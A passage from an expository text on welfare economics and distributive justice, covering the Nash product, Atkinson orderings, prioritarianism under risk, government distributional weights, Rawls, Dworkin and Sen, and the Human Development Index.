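If we drop anonymity but add continuity, the ordering must rank alternatives by a product in which each person's welfare has its own positive exponent. Without either condition, a hierarchy of dictators would also be possible. With anonymity, the exponents are equal and we do not need continuity.

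Written as a sum of logarithms, the product also belongs to the Atkinson family of rules. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) treat the normalized logarithms as utilities in a common unit.

### Proportional gains and differences in need

The main attraction of the rule is that it does not require comparing one person's unit of welfare with another's. This fits the view that each person's welfare has a ratio scale but the scales are not comparable, which Nebel notes Brian Skyrms and Louis Narens have defended.

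Shilov and colleagues give a practical reason to want this. Engineers and economists often measure the loss from selfish behavior by dividing the highest total utility in a game by the total in its worst equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only her own action. In the paper's two-player example, tripling one player's utilities leaves the equilibrium the same but raises this ratio from 6/4 to 13/8. The same ratio computed with products of utilities instead of totals is 9/4 in both cases. Shilov and colleagues concede that any such ratio is a poor measure of the true loss unless we can compare the players' utilities.

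The product also gives equal proportional gains equal weight. Doubling one person's welfare offsets halving another's, so a gain from 1 to 2 offsets a loss from 16 to 8. This favors the worse off without giving them absolute priority. In the example of the million, the policy that leximin favors ranks far below the status quo. Enough small gains can still outweigh a large one. Raising n people from 10 to 10.01 is better than raising one person from 1 to 2 once n exceeds 693.

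If we apply the rule to people's expected utilities, it also ranks coin tosses as Diamond does. Utilities of (1, 11) for certain have a product of 11, whereas a coin toss between (1, 11) and (11, 1) gives each person an expected utility of 6, for a product of 36.

The objection is that the Nash product can ignore real differences between people because they look like differences in units. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units of income, welfare is the square root of income, but a disability halves it for person 2. The sum is largest when person 1 receives 80, and maximin gives person 1 20. The product is largest when the income is divided equally, as it would be without the disability, because halving person 2's welfare at every income halves the product for every division.

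Someone who prefers 80 to 20 or 20 to 80 will think this ignores an important fact. A defender can reply that we often do not know whether a person's low numbers reflect a hard life or a cautious use of the scale. But in the example we do know, and the invariance axiom requires us to disregard what we know.

### Welfare at or below zero

D'Aspremont and Gevers's definition does not rank alternatives that are no better than the origin for at least one person. Weymark and Tsui proved, for continuous orderings that are invariant to separate rescalings and without assuming anonymity, that the product can be extended to such alternatives only in a limited way.

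| Values of welfare | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Products with exponents of zero or more, not all zero | Products with positive exponents |
| Zero or positive | Products with exponents of zero or more, not all zero | None |
| Any | Dictatorship | None |

Strong Pareto fails once we allow zero. For any positive ε, the product ranks (ε, 5) and (5ε/9, 9) equally. As ε approaches zero, these vectors approach (0, 5) and (0, 9), which by continuity are equally good. But strong Pareto requires (0, 9) to be better. A similar argument works for unequal exponents.

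The rule therefore treats all alternatives that leave anyone at zero as equally good. This is awkward in Harsanyi's example of the two patients. With the earlier numbers, giving the drug to patient A leads to utilities of (40, 0) and giving it to patient B leads to (0, 1), so both products are zero. If society can choose by lottery and gives A the drug with probability p, the product of expected utilities is 40p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Under the rule, a fair coin toss is best, however much more A stands to gain.

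We can avoid the ties by giving up continuity. One such rule first compares how many people are above zero, and compares the products of their welfare levels only if the numbers are equal. This rule satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance to separate rescalings whenever welfare is zero or positive. But it ranks (0.001, 0.001) above (0, 1,000), because raising one more person above zero outweighs any gain to people already above it.

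Negative welfare is a worse problem for the Nash product. The product of −2 and −3 is 6, which is more than the product of 1 and 5, so the rule would prefer an alternative in which both people are below zero to one in which both are above it. By the dictatorship result, no other continuous rule can replace the Nash product without comparing people's units. Kaneko and Nakamura's origin avoids the problem only if no state is worse for anyone. The death of everybody may not be bad enough, because some people would rather die than live in constant agony. We could choose a worse origin, but that can change how the rule ranks the other alternatives.

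### Moving the zero

Suppose the origin is worse than having no income, so that its welfare is below 0 on the scale used so far. The Nash product then multiplies together the two people's gains over this lower level. The table shows how the best division of the 100 units of income between them changes with the origin.

| Person 1's welfare in the origin | Person 2's welfare in the origin | Person 1's income | Person 2's income |
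|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| −10 | −10 | 67 | 33 |
| −100 | −100 | 78 | 22 |
| 0 | −10 | 87 | 13 |
| −10 | 0 | 25 | 75 |

The first three rows approach the utilitarian division of 80 to 20 because the rule gives two people's gains almost equal weight when the origin is very far below both of them. A small gain raises the logarithm of the product by roughly the gain divided by the person's distance from the origin, and with such a distant origin the two distances are almost the same. Measuring from a terrible state therefore makes the rule penalize inequality less.

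In the last two rows, the person for whom the origin is worse receives less income, because the same gain is a smaller proportion of that person's distance from the origin. So the rule does weigh one person's gains against another's, with weights that depend on how bad each finds the origin. It is hard to see why dreading everyone's death more than others do should weaken a person's claim to income.

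d'Aspremont and Gevers mention that welfare may be negative throughout if we measure it from a best state, possibly an unattainable one. The theorem then applies to people's shortfalls from this state, and the alternative with the smaller product of shortfalls is better. Shortfalls of 1 and 11 have a product of 11, and shortfalls of 6 and 6 have a product of 36, so this rule prefers the unequal distribution. It satisfies the same anonymity, Pareto and invariance conditions as the Nash product but violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. The Nash product therefore favors equality only because its zero lies below everyone's welfare.

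### An index without an outside zero

Gonczarowski and Segev try to do without an origin. They use people's preferences over lotteries to define a number for the *inefficiency* of each alternative. Six axioms determine this number up to a single choice of unit. Alternatives that are better for people must have lower inefficiency, people's names must not matter, and the inefficiency of a lottery must be the average over its outcomes. Differences in inefficiency must stay the same if we remove some options without changing anyone's best and worst outcomes on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of lotteries that we cannot improve for one person without harming another. They must also stay the same if we combine several copies of the same society. Some alternative must have an inefficiency of zero.

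The resulting index rescales each person's utility so that the distance between her best and worst outcomes on the Pareto frontier is 1. It then adds up the rescaled utilities for each alternative, subtracts this total from the highest possible total, and divides the difference by the number of people. In the example of the three policies, the inefficiency is 0 for A, about 0.10 for B and 0.33 for C.

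This is close to relative utilitarianism, which uses the best and worst of all the alternatives. That is why relative utilitarianism moved A from first place to third when we added policy D, the worst option for everyone. The new index does not have this problem, because D is not on the Pareto frontier.

The size of the index has a meaning, unlike the value of the Nash product, because taking the product's square root preserves the ranking but turns the ratio of 9/4 in the game above into 3/2. Gonczarowski and Segev apply the index to *random serial dictatorship*, in which people take turns in random order to choose an object. They prove that no method that uses only people's rankings of the objects, and gives them no reason to misreport these, can reduce the worst-case inefficiency by more than 28 per cent.

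But the index still depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a policy E that gives the three people 0, 0 and 60. E is on the Pareto frontier because it is the best option for person 3. It widens everyone's range, especially person 3's. The rescaled totals are now 1.4 for A, 1.67 for B, 1.5 for C and 1 for E. E comes last, yet A has again fallen from first place to third. The Nash product still ranks the original policies B, A, C, because the origin has not moved.

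## Atkinson orderings and priority to the worse off

The utilitarian sum and the Nash product are forms of generalized utilitarianism, which adds up g(u) for some increasing function g. For the Nash product, g is the logarithm. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, with at least three people, a social welfare ordering satisfies continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability if and only if it has this form with a continuous g.

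1. By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, continuity guarantees a formula W that gives better vectors higher numbers.
2. Separability applies to every subgroup, and the subgroups overlap. Persons 1 and 2 form one, for example, and persons 2 and 3 another. By a theorem of W. M. Gorman, W must then be an increasing function of a sum, with one term for each person.
3. Anonymity allows us to use the same function g in every term.

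With only two people, separability follows from strong Pareto and adds nothing, so the theorem needs a third person.

We can recover g from the ranking by finding which gains to one person are exactly offset by the same loss to another. Suppose that a fall in person 3's welfare from 16 to 8 would exactly offset any one of these rises in person 1's welfare: from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, or from 4 to 8. Then g increases by the same amount over each rise, as a logarithm does. Separability ensures that person 2's welfare doesn't affect these comparisons.

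### How the scale fixes g

The four conditions allow any continuous increasing g. The invariance axioms leave far fewer.

Suppose that welfare is positive and has a common ratio scale. Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number b must leave the ranking unchanged, so the sums of g(u) and of g(bu) must rank all vectors alike. This happens only if g(bu) is a multiple of g(u) plus a constant. If g is smooth, its slope at u is the weight that a small gain receives when the recipient has welfare u. The ratio of the weights at two welfare levels can then depend only on the ratio of those levels, so the weights at 2 and 4 are in the same proportion as the weights at 20 and 40. This makes the slope a power of u, written u^(−η). The resulting functions are u^(1−η)/(1−η), or log u if η is 1. If η is not negative, they form the *Atkinson* family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson.

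The number η is the *inequality aversion parameter*. If one person has half as much welfare as another, a small gain to the first counts 2^η times as much as the same gain to the second. The two gains count equally when η is 0, and the first counts twice as much when η is 1, four times as much when η is 2 and 64 times as much when η is 6. A negative η would favor the better off.

With a common translation scale, adding the same constant to everyone's welfare must not change the ranking, so the relative weight of two people's gains can depend only on the difference between their welfare levels. If we exclude rules that favor the better off, g must be either linear, which gives the plain sum, or a *Kolm–Pollak* function −e^(−γu), with γ positive. Under a Kolm–Pollak function, a gain counts e^γ times as much if it goes to someone one unit worse off. Cardinal full comparability also requires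 that rescaling everyone's welfare by the same positive factor leave the ranking unchanged, so only the plain sum remains, as in Maskin's theorem. If Nebel is right that limits on measurement do not justify invariance axioms, other shapes of g are still possible.

d'Aspremont and Gevers combine results of Udo Ebert for a weaker form of separability, which applies only between distributions that rank people in the same order from worst off to best off. The rule can then give each position in that order its own weight, as the Gini rule does, in addition to applying the power or exponential function. If the Pigou–Dalton principle also holds, a worse position never has a smaller weight than a better one.

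### The equally distributed equivalent

The sum of g(u) is hard to interpret because adding a constant to g or changing its unit alters the sum but not the ranking. Atkinson instead reported the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. (Atkinson worked with incomes.) For η = 1 it is the geometric mean of people's welfare, and for η = 2 the harmonic mean. The table gives its value for policies A (1, 10, 16), B (4, 8, 9) and C (5, 5, 5).

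| η | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 | A |
| 1 | 5.43 | 6.60 | 5.00 | B |
| 2 | 2.58 | 6.17 | 5.00 | B |
| 6 | 1.25 | 4.94 | 5.00 | C |

A is best if η is below about 0.67, C if it is above about 5.65, and B in between. As η rises further, the equally distributed equivalent approaches the welfare of the worst-off person.

Dividing the equally distributed equivalent by the mean gives a measure of equality. At η = 1 it is 0.60 for A, 0.94 for B and 1 for C, so a society with distribution A could lose 40 per cent of its total welfare and be no worse off if it shared the rest equally. *Tax Salience* (2026) proves, for consumption, that this is the only measure that equals 1 whenever everyone has the same amount and ranks distributions as the welfare function does when multiplied by the mean. The UN's inequality-adjusted human development index uses this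 measure with η = 1.

Blackorby and colleagues use the same idea to derive generalized utilitarianism without assuming separability. They require that replacing the welfare of any subgroup with its equally distributed equivalent leave the outcome equally good. Under the Nash product, for instance, replacing the welfare of persons 2 and 3 in A with √160, about 12.6 each, keeps the product at 160. An equal mixture of the lowest welfare and the average violates this requirement. It gives A a score of 5. The equivalent for the pair (10, 16) is 11.5, but (1, 11.5, 11.5) scores 4.5. Together with continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto, the requirement implies that outcomes are ranked by the sum of g(u), with the same g for groups of every size.

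### Moving the zero and changing the unit

An Atkinson ordering depends on where the zero of the welfare scale is set. Suppose we add 20 to everyone's welfare numbers. At η = 2 the equally distributed equivalents become 27.6 for A, 26.8 for B and 25 for C, so A now ranks above B, although each person would still gain or lose the same amount in a move from one to the other. In A, person 3 had sixteen times as much welfare as person 1 but now has less than twice as much, so person 1's gains get much less extra weight.

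The Kolm–Pollak ordering with γ of about 0.69, which ranks by the sum of −2^(−u), gives equally distributed equivalents of 2.58 for A, 5.46 for B and 5 for C. Adding 20 to everyone's numbers raises each of these by exactly 20. But the ranking depends on the unit. Dividing all the numbers by 10 changes it from B, C, A to A, B, C.

The two families also differ in how much they allow one person to lose for another's gain. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) starts with two people, Ana and Ben, who have the same income, and asks how far Ana's income could fall without making the outcome worse if Ben's became enormous. Under an Atkinson ordering of incomes with η = 2, it can never fall below half its original level. With η of 1 or less, it can fall all the way to zero. Under a Kolm–Pollak ordering, Ana has some protection only if her starting income is high enough, however large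 γ is. With γ of 0.69, she keeps at least 4 if she starts with 5, but could lose everything if she starts with 1. Protection seems most important at low incomes, which counts against the Kolm–Pollak orderings.

The Atkinson orderings are hard to extend to people with zero or negative welfare. If η is 1 or more, g falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, so we cannot extend it continuously. We can if η is between 0 and 1, and Blackorby and Bossert report that the extended function must then be −β|u|^(1−η) for negative u, where β is a positive constant. But this function is convex below zero, so the rule favors inequality there. With η = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, it ranks (−1, −9), which scores −4, above (−5, −5), which scores about −4.5. A negative η corrects this below zero, but then the rule favors inequality above zero.

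Only a function that is linear on each side of zero, and at least as steep below zero as above it, avoids the problem on both sides. If β is 2, a transfer from someone above zero to someone below it is an improvement, but a transfer between two people on the same side of zero makes no difference. So someone who thinks that some lives are worse than nothing, and that the worst of them should have priority over the others, can't combine a common ratio scale with the other conditions. The Kolm–Pollak functions give priority to the worse off at every level, but they need a meaningful unit.

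### The case for priority

Invariance axioms can limit g to a family of functions, but we need an ethical argument to explain why gains to the worse off should count for more. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) credits Atkinson with showing in 1970 that a sum of g(u) satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle exactly when g is increasing and concave. If the transfers must be strict improvements, g must be strictly concave, which is the definition of *prioritarianism*. The ethical argument must then explain why, in a society with welfare (4, 8, 9), moving one unit from person 3 to person 1 makes things better.

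In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit distinguished two views. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. On what he called the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, whether or not anyone else is better off. He compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

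Parfit's main reason for taking the Priority View seriously was the *levelling-down objection* to egalitarianism. Changing A from (1, 10, 16) to (1, 1, 1) removes all inequality by harming two people and helps nobody. An egalitarian may think the change bad overall but has to admit that the result is better in one respect, which a prioritarian can deny.

But using the formula does not show which of the two views someone holds. Because the equally distributed equivalent is the mean multiplied by a measure of equality, an egalitarian who cares about both the mean and equality could rank all distributions exactly as a prioritarian does, though for different reasons. At η = 1 she would say that levelling down raises equality from 0.60 to 1 while the mean falls from 9 to 1. Their rankings differ when the egalitarian uses a rule that violates separability, such as the Gini rule.

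Matthew Adler argues for priority on grounds of fairness in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). He holds that a person has a claim in favor of one outcome over another if she is better off in it, and that her claim is stronger the more she gains and the worse off she is. In the transfer from person 3 to person 1, each has one unit at stake, but person 1 is worse off, so her claim is stronger. This gives the Pigou–Dalton principle. People whose welfare is the same in both outcomes have no claim, which supports separability. If a change helps some people and harms no one, nobody has a claim against it, which gives strong Pareto. Together with anonymity and continuity, these principles give a sum of g(u) with g strictly concave.

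The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* treats both utilitarianism and prioritarianism as welfarist, so they disagree only about how to combine people's welfare. A utilitarian can also think in terms of claims, but measures a claim's strength only by the size of the gain. Adler thinks that a low level of welfare itself strengthens a claim, because people lead separate lives and one person's gains cannot compensate another for a worse life.

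### Unanimous preferences under risk

Risk creates a harder problem for prioritarians. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem implies that a prioritarian who identifies welfare with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has to give up either the Pareto condition for lotteries or the requirement that society maximize expected utility.

*Ex post prioritarianism* gives up the Pareto condition. It calculates the sum of g(u) for each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. Suppose policy C gives everyone 5 for certain, while a coin toss gives everyone 10 on heads and 1 on tails. Each person's expected welfare from the coin toss is 5.5, so people who maximize expected welfare all prefer it to C. At η = 1, the ex post prioritarian values the coin toss the same as a certain welfare of 3.2 for everyone, and so chooses C. Concern about inequality cannot explain this choice, because everyone is equally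 well off whichever way the coin lands.

*Ex ante prioritarianism*, the type of rule that Diamond and Sen had in mind, applies g to each person's expected welfare and never overrides a unanimous preference of this kind. But it can choose a gamble that is certain to turn out worse than the alternative. Suppose g is the square root, and compare a coin toss between (1, 9) and (9, 1) with (4.5, 4.5) for certain. The coin toss gives both people an expected welfare of 5, so the ex ante rule ranks it higher. Yet the square roots sum to 4 in both of its outcomes and to about 4.2 in (4.5, 4.5), so a planner who follows the rule knows before the toss that she will regret the result.

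In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009), Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object to the ex post version by comparing two cases. In the first, someone will soon develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability. She can take only one treatment, and must take it before she knows which impairment she will have. Suppose her welfare would be 2 with the severe impairment and 8 with the slight one, and each treatment would add 2 if she has the condition it treats. She has no reason to prefer either treatment, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her sake has none either. They think the stranger should help the worse off in the second case, where one person is certain to have the severe impairment and another the slight one.

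An ex post prioritarian makes the same choice in both cases. With logarithms, she compares 4 × 8 = 32 for the first treatment with 2 × 10 = 20 for the second, so she treats the severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the Priority View overlooks the moral difference between a trade-off within one life and a conflict between separate people.

Roger Crisp replied in 2011 that priority for the worse off is itself a plausible response to the separateness of persons. A prioritarian can also accept the verdict in the first case by holding that a benefit matters more if it reaches someone in a bad state, whether or not anybody else exists. But if the treatment for the slight impairment added 2.1 instead of 2, it would be the better prospect for her, and on this view the stranger would have to act against her interests as well as her wishes.

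The ex ante rule distinguishes the two cases correctly, since it is indifferent in the first and favors the worse off in the second, but it has the defect shown by the coin toss. In 2010 Marc Fleurbaey proposed a third rule, which ranks policies by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. This rule ranks the coin toss between 10 and 1 for everyone above policy C, and (4.5, 4.5) above the toss between (1, 9) and (9, 1). It also matches the judgments of Otsuka and Voorhoeve in both of their cases.

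Fleurbaey's rule still overrides the two people who would both prefer the toss between (1, 9) and (9, 1). He argues that unanimity carries less weight when it depends on ignorance, since one of the two will wish afterwards that they had the certain 4.5. A more serious problem is that the rule violates separability under risk. Suppose we add a second person, whose welfare is 5 whatever happens, to the first impairment case. With logarithms, the expected equivalents are now 5.4 for treating the severe impairment and 5.1 for treating the slight one, so adding someone whom the choice does not affect breaks the tie.

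### Income weights in government

Governments rarely measure welfare, but some give extra weight to income gains for poor people. This need not give priority to the worse off in the sense above. In Adler and Decancq's *Well-Being Measurement* (2021), an analyst first converts people's incomes, health and other circumstances into numbers for well-being, and then applies a social welfare function to those numbers.

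Suppose one person has an income of 25, another has 100, and each person's welfare is the square root of their income. An extra unit of income raises welfare by about 0.10 for the poorer person and 0.05 for the richer one, so a utilitarian gives the poorer person's gain in income twice the weight. A prioritarian with η = 1 gives it four times the weight, because the poorer person also has half as much welfare. The first doubling reflects the diminishing marginal welfare of income, and the second reflects the extra weight given to welfare gains for the worse off.

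Official *distributional weights* capture the first factor. The usual formula divides a reference income, such as the median, by the person's own income and raises the result to the power of the *elasticity of marginal utility*, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when income rises by one per cent. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare at any income. Weighting in this way is utilitarian, equivalent to η = 0 in welfare. The table shows how the weight depends on the elasticity.

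| Elasticity | Source | Quarter of median income | Half of median | Twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | UK discount rate, 2026 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | Layard and others, 2008 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 | US Circular A-4, 2023 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | Groom and Maddison, 2018 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.35 |

The Green Book is the British government's guidance on appraising public spending. Its 2022 edition used 1.3 for distributional weights, but the government assumes 1.0 when it compares costs and benefits at different dates. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) multiplies this 1.0 by expected consumption growth of 2 per cent a year, since people get less out of each pound as they become richer. It then adds 1.5 per cent for impatience and catastrophic risk to reach the standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent. The guidance cites the estimates of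 1.3 and 1.5, which would raise the rate to 4.1 or 4.5 per cent. It is hard to see why the value of a pound should fall faster with income between two people alive today than between the present and the future. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new Green Book of February 2026 steers officials more strongly towards distributional weights where they are relevant.

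The US Office of Management and Budget introduced weights in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing federal regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) lists them among the revision's new options, so agencies did not have to use them. With an elasticity of 1.4, a rule would pass the weighted test if it cost a household at twice the median income $600 and gave a household at half the median $100, because the weighted cost is $227 and the weighted benefit is $264.

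OMB issued its revision of Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023 and applied it to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The first analysis with distributional weights appeared in the Federal Register in 2024, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's report is by someone who worked on that analysis at the Food and Drug Administration. On 12 February 2025, under the Trump administration, OMB rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 version in a memorandum on the White House's list.

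Critics of the weights had objected to their effects on richer households. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* argues that applying them to property losses could make regulation very inefficient. At an elasticity of 1.4, for example, preventing a $100 loss for a household at twice the median income counts as a benefit of only $38. The article also objects to OMB's assumption that richer people's greater willingness to pay to reduce risks to life exactly offsets the weights. If willingness to pay rises only in proportion to income, the weighted value of saving a life is about 24 per cent lower at twice the median income than at the median. Other critics thought that agencies should also count the cost of redistribution itself, because people change what they earn and report in response to it. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still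 supports revising the old circular, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

None of these disputes concerns priority in welfare, which would need a further judgment. Take an elasticity of 1, so that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and two people with incomes of £10,000 and £40,000. An extra pound raises the poorer person's welfare four times as much. To apply an Atkinson ordering to welfare, we also have to choose the income at which welfare is zero. If that income is £1,000, an ordering with η = 1 gives the poorer person's extra pound about 6.4 times as much weight as the richer person's, and if it is £5,000, 12 times as much.

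## Primary goods, resources and capabilities

John Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and Amartya Sen all argued that judgments about justice should not be based on welfare, because people who have long been deprived may be content with little and people with expensive tastes may be discontented with a lot. The three disagreed about what to count instead.

### Adaptation and expensive tastes

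In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen concluded that people with no hope of improvement adjust their desires to what seems possible. If we measured welfare by what people report, leximin would give the widowers priority for medical care.

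Kenneth Arrow raised the problem of expensive tastes in a 1973 article on Rawls. Some people, he wrote, are unhappy without plovers' eggs and claret from before the phylloxera blight, so a planner who equalizes welfare must give them more than people who enjoy plain food. In the earlier example, welfare was the square root of income, halved for person 2, and equal welfare meant giving him 80 of the 100 units. This may seem right if he has a disability, but most people would refuse if he had acquired a taste for old claret. The utility profile is the same in both cases, so a welfarist rule has to treat them alike.

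A welfarist can answer the first argument that reports of satisfaction are a poor measure of welfare. Blackorby and Bossert's comprehensive notion of well-being, for instance, could count the widows' poor health whether or not they complained about it. This doesn't answer the objection about expensive tastes, which is that the claret drinker has no claim on other people even if he really is worse off on plain food.

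The two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because the first treats people's wants as products of their circumstances, while the second holds people responsible for them. G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 that responsibility for a taste depends on whether the person could have avoided it. On his view, someone who happens to love photography, an expensive hobby, and hate fishing, a cheap one, has bad luck that others should compensate. Dworkin disagreed, because people identify with their tastes and would not want to lose them. He made an exception for cravings that a person wishes he did not have.

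### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls compared people by their *primary goods*, the things that citizens need whatever they want to do with their lives. His list contains basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that go with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and "the social bases of self-respect". A government can observe most of these without asking how satisfied anyone is.

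Rawls thought that citizens can take responsibility for their aims and adjust them to the share of goods they can fairly expect. Someone who develops a taste for claret therefore has no claim to more income. Under Rawls's principles, the two people in the example receive 50 units each, assuming an unequal division would not increase the total.

An equal division of 100 units of primary goods gives two people 50 each, even if one of them has a disability. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen objected that Rawls treated goods as advantages in themselves, when what matters is what goods do for people. A person who cannot walk may need far more income than others to get to work. Rawls replied that his theory first considers citizens whose needs fall within a normal range, and that legislators can provide for illness and accidents later, once they know how common they are. His reply leaves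 special needs to a principle other than the comparison of primary goods.

### Dworkin's auction and insurance market

In the second part of *What Is Equality?* (1981), Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who want to divide its resources equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and an auctioneer sells everything on the island, adjusting the lots and prices until nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. A person who wants claret pays a price that reflects how much other people want it, so he bears the cost of his taste.

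The auction can't distribute health or talent, which Dworkin also counted as resources. He asked instead how much insurance people would buy if everyone had the same risk of a disability and the same number of clamshells. A government can then collect the premiums as taxes and pay disabled people the amount the average person would have insured for. Dworkin thought no amount of compensation could make up for blindness.

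The result depends on how the disability affects how useful income is. Suppose each of our two people is equally likely to have the disability and maximizes expected welfare. If it imposes a fixed cost of 30 units for a wheelchair and care, and any income left over is as useful as anyone else's, they would insure so that the disabled person gets 65 and the other gets 35, leaving each with 35 to spend on other things.

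But if the disability halves the welfare that someone gets from any income, they would rather have the money when they are healthy, because it does more for them then. If the market lets them bet on staying healthy, they would agree to 80 units for the healthy person and 20 for the disabled one. If it only sells insurance against disability, they would buy none, and the healthy and the disabled person would each get 50. John Roemer pointed out in 1985 that Dworkin's insurance can harm the people it is supposed to compensate. In both cases here, the bets give the same division as maximizing the utilitarian sum, as we would expect from Harsanyi's impartial observer.

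### Sen's functionings and capabilities

Sen proposed looking at what people can do and be. He used the term *functionings* for achievements such as being well nourished, moving about and taking part in the life of the community. A bicycle, for instance, is a good that provides transport. Riding it gives someone mobility, which is a functioning, and perhaps pleasure. Two people with identical bicycles have different amounts of mobility if one of them can't ride.

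A person's *capability set* contains all the combinations of functionings she could choose. Sen used it because achievements alone leave out freedom. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could have eaten.

The table shows how each approach divides the 100 units, with person 1's share first. The last row assumes that the square-root numbers measure functionings instead of welfare, and that the aim is to equalize them.

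| Approach | Disability costs 30 units | Disability halves what any income achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 35, 65 | 80, 20 |
| Equal primary goods | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Insurance, with bets either way | 35, 65 | 80, 20 |
| Equal functionings | 35, 65 | 20, 80 |

Sen did not claim that capabilities should be made equal regardless of the loss. In the last column, moving from the utilitarian division to equality lowers person 1's achievement from 8.9 to 4.5 and raises person 2's from 2.2 to 4.5. A planner can see from capabilities that person 2 is worse off, but still needs a rule for how much weight to give this.

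### Weighing several goods

All three approaches compare people by several goods at once. Arrow thought that combining these into one index was in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare, the problem that primary goods were supposed to avoid. Rawls reduced the difficulty by giving the basic liberties priority, so that under the difference principle we mainly compare income, wealth and positions of authority. Dworkin used the auction prices as weights. Sen accepted that we often cannot rank two people unless one has more of everything or we can agree on a range of weights. We must also decide whether to value a capability set by the option the person chooses, by its best option or by the number of options.

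Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, treat each dimension of an evaluation as if it were a person and its measure as that person's utility function, so theorems about aggregating people's utilities also apply to dimensions. But the dimensions may have different kinds of scale, whereas everyone's welfare plausibly has the same kind. Pleasure, for example, might have a ratio scale and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal one.

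Suppose someone with 4 units of pleasure and a beauty rank of 1, written (4, 1), is exactly as well off as someone at (1, 2). If the ranks are only ordinal, we can rewrite 2 as 3 and leave 1 unchanged, so (4, 1) is also as good as (1, 3). But (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), which is a contradiction. No amount of pleasure can therefore exactly offset a difference in beauty. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved general impossibility results of this kind for dimensions with different scales. Hedden and Nebel note that treating the pleasure numbers as ordinal too would throw away information, and that turning the beauty ranks into scores would be arbitrary. They trace the impossibility to an overly restrictive view of how measurement limits aggregation.

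### The Human Development Index

The best-known index inspired by the capability approach is the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each indicator, which are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, 0 and 18 years for the schooling a child can expect, 0 and 15 years for the average schooling of adults, and $100 and $75,000 for income. An indicator's index is its distance from the minimum divided by the range. For income, UNDP uses logarithms, since an extra dollar expands capabilities less as income rises. The education index is the average of the two schooling indices.

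Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three resulting numbers, and since then it has been their geometric mean. Here are the 2023 values for Benin and Nepal, with the arithmetic mean for comparison.

| | Benin | Index | Nepal | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 60.8 | 0.628 | 70.4 | 0.775 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 10.4 | 0.578 | 13.8 | 0.767 |
| Adults' schooling (years) | 3.2 | 0.213 | 4.5 | 0.300 |
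| Education, combined | | 0.396 | | 0.534 |
| Income per head | $3,806 | 0.550 | $4,726 | 0.582 |
| Geometric mean (HDI) | | 0.515 | | 0.622 |
| Arithmetic mean | | 0.525 | | 0.630 |

Nepal is ahead on every indicator, so any positive weights would rank it first. The choice of mean matters more when a country does well in one dimension and badly in another. A country with indices of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.60 would have an arithmetic mean of 0.633, slightly above Nepal's, but a geometric mean of 0.584.

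The geometric mean also removes an arbitrary choice. Under the arithmetic mean, the maximums affect the weights, so a lower maximum for life expectancy makes each year count for more. Under the geometric mean, changing the maximum for life expectancy or income multiplies every country's HDI by the same factor and leaves the ranking the same, as long as no country exceeds the maximum. For the same reason, the ranking given by the Nash product doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility.

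Like the Nash product, the HDI depends on where the zeros are set. UNDP sets the zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower life expectancy. With this zero, one more year of life expectancy in Benin raises the HDI by as much as $355 of extra income per head. If the zero were 40 years, the extra year would raise the HDI by as much as $728 would.

Martin Ravallion criticized these trade-offs in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). The next table gives the extra income per head that would raise the index as much as one more year of life expectancy, using the current minimums and maximums for both means. The first and last countries are invented.

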